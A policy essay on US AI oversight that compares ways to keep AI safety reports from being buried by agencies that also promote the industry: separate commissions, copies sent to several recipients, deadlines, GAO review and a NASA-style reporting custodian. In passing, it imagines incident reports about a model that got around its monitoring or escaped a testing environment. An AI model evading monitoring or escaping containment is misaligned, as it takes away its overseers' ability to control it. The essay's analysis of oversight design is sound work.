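Megaspeed may be the closest thing to such a case so far. Lau and colleagues mention Nvidia's lawyers but not the White House in their account of Commerce's decision to hand over the investigation. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership. From January, Democrats can subpoena the department's records, which may show who decided to give up the case and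 why.

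## Ways to separate or check the two roles in AI reporting

In 1974, Congress took nuclear safety away from the promoters of nuclear power and allowed the president to dismiss the new regulators only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Because of a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, Congress probably can't give an AI regulator the same protection from dismissal.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

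The old protection relied on a 1935 case, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said they didn't fit his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of any of the faults the statute lists as grounds for dismissal.

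Slaughter sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling the 1935 case by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can answer for his subordinates only if he can remove them at will. The FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, penalizes companies or takes them to court. A reporting regulator would do at least some of these things, so the president could fire its commissioners for embarrassing a company he likes, even if they had no duty to promote AI.

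Lawyers differ on how far the ruling reaches. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court ruled only on the FTC, and describes similar protections at other agencies as "on precarious legal footing". The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) treats the NRC's independence as over. The difference hardly matters in practice, because Trump had already dismissed an NRC commissioner a year before the ruling.

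The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook on the Fed's board while she contests her dismissal. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the ruling is interim and that Trump could try again after giving her notice and a chance to respond. The majority relied on a long national tradition of keeping central banking away from politics, and Congress can't create such a tradition for a new AI agency.

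The Court also left room for bodies that exercise no executive power. Congress might ask a panel of experts who are protected from removal to read AI reports and pass on warnings, while another agency sets rules and imposes penalties. This is legally risky, because the dissenting justices thought the ruling would remove protection even from members of the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate anyone. Agencies within Congress are a safer option, and Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) lists them among the questions the Court left open.

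Congress can still make a commission harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. Congress might, for instance, require four votes out of five to raise a reporting threshold. But a president can deny a commission its quorum by leaving seats empty. An industry that needs licenses will want those seats filled, because the agency can't approve anything without a quorum. A reporting agency without a quorum may stop asking questions, which gives the companies it oversees no reason to complain.

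### Changing the orders or the boss

The simplest reform is a purpose clause. Congress would tell whoever handles AI reports to consider only safety and security, and forbid them to weigh a report's effect on exports, investment or American leadership. The clause would have to ban those considerations outright, because the FAA's 1996 clause ranked safety first but left some promotional duties in place. The ban would matter most in the analysis and escalation of reports, where officials have the most discretion.

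The Regulatory Review proposes that the NRC use its safety statutes as a "backbone" against presidential pressure, because since 2024 courts have decided for themselves what an unclear statute means. This works better for licenses than for confidential reports, because a court can't act until somebody sues, and nobody can sue over a report they don't know exists. A secretary could also quietly ignore a purpose clause, even though only Congress could repeal it.

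Congress could also separate a bureau inside Commerce from the department's promotional work. The Senate would confirm its head, its money would have a separate line in the budget, and its staff could not do export work. Japan's limits on staff rotation suggest also barring officials who review reports from later moving to an office that promotes AI. These measures would mainly protect collection and verification, which need enough staff and a steady budget. The rotation rule could make it harder to hire good engineers, who may not want a job that keeps them from later moving to a more appealing one in AI promotion.

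Funding is far from certain. The June 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act authorized $100 million a year for three years, but the July version dropped that authorization, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Even a well-funded bureau would still answer to the secretary. Congress could try to bar the secretary from firing its head without cause, because the Supreme Court did not decide whether such protection is lawful for officials appointed by a department head. But to rely on the older cases that allowed it, Congress would probably have to let the secretary choose the bureau's head without the Senate's consent, which would work against making the head independent of the secretary.

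If a secretary creates a separate bureau by order, the department could later undo the separation, as Interior did in 2026 when it merged offshore safety back into leasing. A bureau created by statute would be harder to undo, but Congress would still decide its budget every year.

A separate agency would protect every step of AI reporting from the commerce secretary, but not from the president. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has outlined one called the National AI Charter Authority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), it would license smaller AI companies, manage federal testing and oversee compliance, with advice from a bipartisan council of state attorneys general. Executives would sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. Charter fees would pay for the authority, making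 it less dependent on Congress's yearly budget. The fees would also give it a financial interest in having many AI companies to charter, similar to the former Minerals Management Service's interest in oil but weaker.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three, the most prominent bills on the subject, would put a new regulator in Commerce rather than in a separate agency. The usual argument for using Commerce is speed, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so this may save less time than it seems. Only Congress could merge a separate agency into Commerce, though a president could still leave it without leaders.

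### Copies, deadlines and summaries

These reforms try to change what officials want. It may be easier to make sure that someone else knows what they received.

The simplest check is to send every report to a second department and to Congress at the same time as Commerce gets it. Export licensing works a little like this, since other departments can see applications and appeal decisions on them. For AI, the extra copies would mostly help ensure that urgent warnings are passed on. If Commerce waited a week to warn the energy department about an attack on power grids, Homeland Security could warn it instead.

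The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give Congress less information. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, the secretary would send Congress each emergency order restricting a model and report twice a year on how he has used this power. Congress would not find out when he had read something alarming and done nothing.

Sending copies of a report to several recipients has drawbacks. A report may describe how a company guards its model, and each extra recipient is another place from which the report could be stolen. Two departments may each assume that the other is dealing with a problem the report describes. Commerce could also end the practice simply by no longer making the copies, so it would be better for the companies to send all the copies themselves. Stopping them would then take an instruction that several companies and a few congressional staff would notice.

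Reports to other agencies could also help Commerce check what companies tell it. A House bill would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact each year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish most of the information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If the published reports included a very large training center whose owner had told Commerce nothing, Commerce would know to contact the owner.

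A regulator can also fail to act on a report without leaving a record, and deadlines address this weakness. For example, the law could give Commerce 72 hours after a serious report to either warn a list of named agencies or sign a statement explaining why it had not. Officials could still decide not to send a warning, but there would be a record of who made that decision and why.

It matters what happens when the government misses its deadline. Under Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's bill, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. MeriTalk reports that the company could release the model if the government ran out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same flaw in a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, Commerce's testing center, because the test would be only as strict as CAISI's staffing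 allowed. A better default for reports would be to send the warning automatically if Commerce misses the 72-hour deadline.

Commerce could publish a yearly summary showing the public how many serious reports it received, how many it passed on and how long that took. But only about five American companies build the most advanced models, so even a count could identify one of them. The law should cover whole categories of information, because the 1957 rule on publishing reactor advice did not cover the later cooling tests. A short deadline also carries a risk, since an official with only three days to act may send out every doubtful result until nobody reads the warnings.

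A court can order an agency to do what a statute requires by a set date, so a deadline is harder to ignore than a general statement of purpose. Commerce could more easily weaken a publication requirement by releasing a summary on time that contains no useful information.

### Inspectors, auditors and informants

Commerce's inspector general could compare the date of an alarming AI report with the date the department warned anyone. But the president can dismiss inspectors general too, and Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025.

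GAO is better protected because it works for Congress. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. The *Slaughter* decision doesn't change this, so GAO is one of the few federal bodies that could review the handling of AI reports without fear of angering the president. But the bills mostly give it other work. The July FRONTIER Act would have GAO study the market for private verifiers and their independence from the industry. The June draft would have it audit how companies protect their models' parameters, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Neither task includes checking what Commerce does with the reports.

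Reviews by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are slow, so they are more useful for discouraging neglect than for catching it quickly. An administration can also refuse to hand over records. GAO can sue, but it lost its best-known lawsuit, against Vice President Dick Cheney, in 2002.

Outside auditors check the companies, not Commerce. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor who sees a company's test records can tell whether its report left something out. This is the check that a government office is technically least equipped to make.

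But a company can fire an auditor it has hired. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new auditing profession. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Krywko (2026) points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them, which is a problem for either approach.

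A law that requires auditors to report to Commerce also makes them a small check on the department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill drafted by Anthropic under which registered evaluators would notify Commerce of an imminent danger within 72 hours. Only Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The judge's review would protect a company if the Commerce secretary acted rashly, but nothing in the procedure would protect the public if the secretary never went to court.

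The government has little power to keep the accord's auditors in place. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House group putting the accord into practice, has no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

Informants can report problems that auditors miss. The company's testers know whether a report is complete, and Commerce's analysts know whether anyone acted on it, so both need a channel for raising concerns. Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the June draft would protect against retaliation, and Anthropic's bill would also protect whistleblowers. The channel should lead outside Commerce, to GAO or a congressional committee, because analysts may need to complain about the secretary. Some informants will be wrong or merely angry, so someone has to sort through their claims. If the government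 exposes one informant, as Japan's trade ministry apparently did, others will keep quiet regardless of their legal protection.

### The NASA model

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's pilots.

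The FAA started a program in 1975 to collect reports of near misses. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976.

A pilot sends NASA a report with their name on it. Experienced pilots and controllers read it, call the pilot if they have questions, remove details that identify the pilot, and put the rest in a public database. If they see a hazard, they alert the FAA. The FAA pays for the system but may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and meets a few other conditions.

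NASA is neutral in the sense that it can't punish pilots, which is why they trust it. It still has a promotional mission, since its aeronautics research is supposed to help American aviation. By this standard, CAISI would be a plausible custodian of voluntary AI reports, because it knows the technology and can't compel or fine a company. A university or a government-funded research center could also do the job, and would be more independent of the Commerce secretary.

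A custodian for AI reports would improve collection by encouraging candor. An engineer might describe a model that briefly got around its monitoring, even if the incident was too small for a mandatory rule to require a report. A custodian would help less with escalation because, as in aviation, the regulator could ignore its alerts. The FAA can ignore NASA's, although the public database lets outsiders see what NASA knew.

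AI reports would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots' reports. Thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake, but if a report describes an unreleased model that escaped a testing environment, readers will be able to narrow the source to a few companies. The custodian would therefore have to publish less than NASA does. It also couldn't replace mandatory reports, because a regulator has to know which company has the dangerous model. The system would depend on an agreement with the regulator, and companies would stop sending reports if the regulator ended its funding or used one report to punish the company that sent it.

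### Promotion in other departments

Moving the reports out of Commerce doesn't separate them from promotion. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put mandatory testing in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department is well suited to this work because it has large supercomputers, national laboratories and decades of experience testing dangerous things in secret. But it also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's development programs. Under a November 2025 order called the Genesis Mission, it is building an AI platform for scientific research, and it has offered its land for private AI data centers. The lobbying firm BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) describes the department's policies as part of the administration's plan for powering those centers.

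The NSA and the Defense Department are customers of AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A customer wants the product to work, which makes it a demanding tester. But a spy agency that learns a model is unusually good at breaking into computers may see it as a useful tool as well as a danger, and would then have a reason to keep the finding secret.

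The Justice Department now has a promotional task as well. Its AI task force, set up in October 2026, is to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). At the task force's request, federal prosecutors should notify it before they bring charges in AI cases. If an agency referred a company to the Justice Department for a false report, the case might therefore go through an office with an interest in the industry's health.

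The Super Intelligence Force combines the two roles at the top. It deals with the companies about their auditors, and Trump also gave it the job of keeping America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

No department is free of conflicts of interest, so the choice is between stronger and weaker ones. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill would put Homeland Security in charge of incident reports. That department probably has the least stake in the AI industry's growth. It buys AI too, but nobody judges it by American AI exports. Commerce's conflict is unusually direct because its secretary can announce export sales.

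### Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

Three governments have already chosen someone to receive reports from AI developers.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office of the European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Time to report a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
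| Industry the recipient promotes | AI | None | Banking and insurance |
| Evidence so far | The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026 | First yearly summary due in 2027 | Law takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's arrangement is the closest to Commerce's. The AI Office belongs to the Commission's digital directorate, which also funds AI research and promotes large European computing centers, and the office has both innovation and safety staff. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's computing threshold. As a check, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which makes it harder for the office to claim it wasn't warned. The conflict may also be milder in the EU because most of the companies reporting there are American rather than European.

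California's emergency office, which usually deals with fires and earthquakes, does not promote AI companies, but it presumably has few people who can tell a serious AI incident from a trivial one. Large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The elected state attorney general brings the penalty cases, so the governor's appointees don't decide everything. The same law started planning for a public computing cluster but gave that work to a different agency.

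New York chose a regulator that knows how to examine powerful companies. The regulator's statute requires it to help banks and insurers grow in the state, so it both promotes and regulates finance, but it does not have both roles for AI.

None of these systems has produced enough evidence to show which recipient works best. California's summaries will be the first useful test if they include how long the office took to act. Congress could also end the experiment by overriding state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the newer bills would leave stronger state laws in force. A state that receives its own report provides another check, because a commerce secretary can't stop it from raising concerns.

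### Two packages compared

In the earlier example, a company reports on a Monday that its model can break into a simulated power grid, and the commerce secretary is due to attend the signing of an export deal that week.

The first package keeps reporting at Commerce, but companies send each report to Homeland Security and two congressional committees at the same time. Commerce has 72 hours to issue a warning or sign an explanation, and GAO can read the files. The second package creates a five-member commission whose only purpose is safety. The commission receives the reports and shares them as it sees fit.

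| | Commerce with checks | New commission |
|---|---|---|
| Getting started | Months, if existing staff begin with a survey like that of 2024 | A year or two of hiring and rule-writing |
| Monday | Four offices have the report | One office has it |
| Thursday | Commerce must warn or explain | The commissioners decide, with no deal to protect |
| Friday, if nobody has acted | Homeland Security or a committee can still object | Nobody else knows |
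| If the president wants silence | He can order both departments to comply, but Congress has its copies | He can dismiss the commissioners |
| Undoing it | Congress repeals the checks, or the recipients stop reading | Congress abolishes the commission, or the president leaves it without a quorum |

Some invented numbers help compare them. Suppose Commerce would fail to act on 30 percent of alarming reports, and the commission, which has nothing to promote, on only 15 percent. Suppose Homeland Security would fail to act on 40 percent of its copies, and the busy committees on 70 percent. Suppose also that in one case in ten the president wants silence and every executive agency obeys.

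Under the first package, Commerce with checks, a warning is lost in ordinary cases only if all the recipients fail, which happens 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 8.4 percent of the time. Ordinary cases are nine out of ten. In the tenth, the president wants silence and only the committees can still act, and they fail 70 percent of the time. The overall share of warnings lost is therefore 0.9 × 8.4 + 0.1 × 70, or about 15 percent. Under the commission, it is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 100, or about 24 percent. To do as well as Commerce with checks, the commission would have to fail to act on no more than about 5 percent of reports in ordinary cases.

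The result depends on the readers acting independently. If Homeland Security tends to assume that Commerce is handling the reports, and so fails to act on 80 percent of those that Commerce neglects, the first package loses about 22 percent and its advantage almost disappears. Sending more copies doesn't help if each reader waits for another to act, which is a reason to give the second department a deadline as well.

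Congress could also combine the two packages. On the original numbers, a commission that shared its reports with the same readers would lose about 11 percent of warnings. It would lose about 4 fewer warnings in every 100 than the first package, which keeps the reports in Commerce, and about 13 fewer than a commission that didn't share copies. Congress could require the copies first and debate the commission later.
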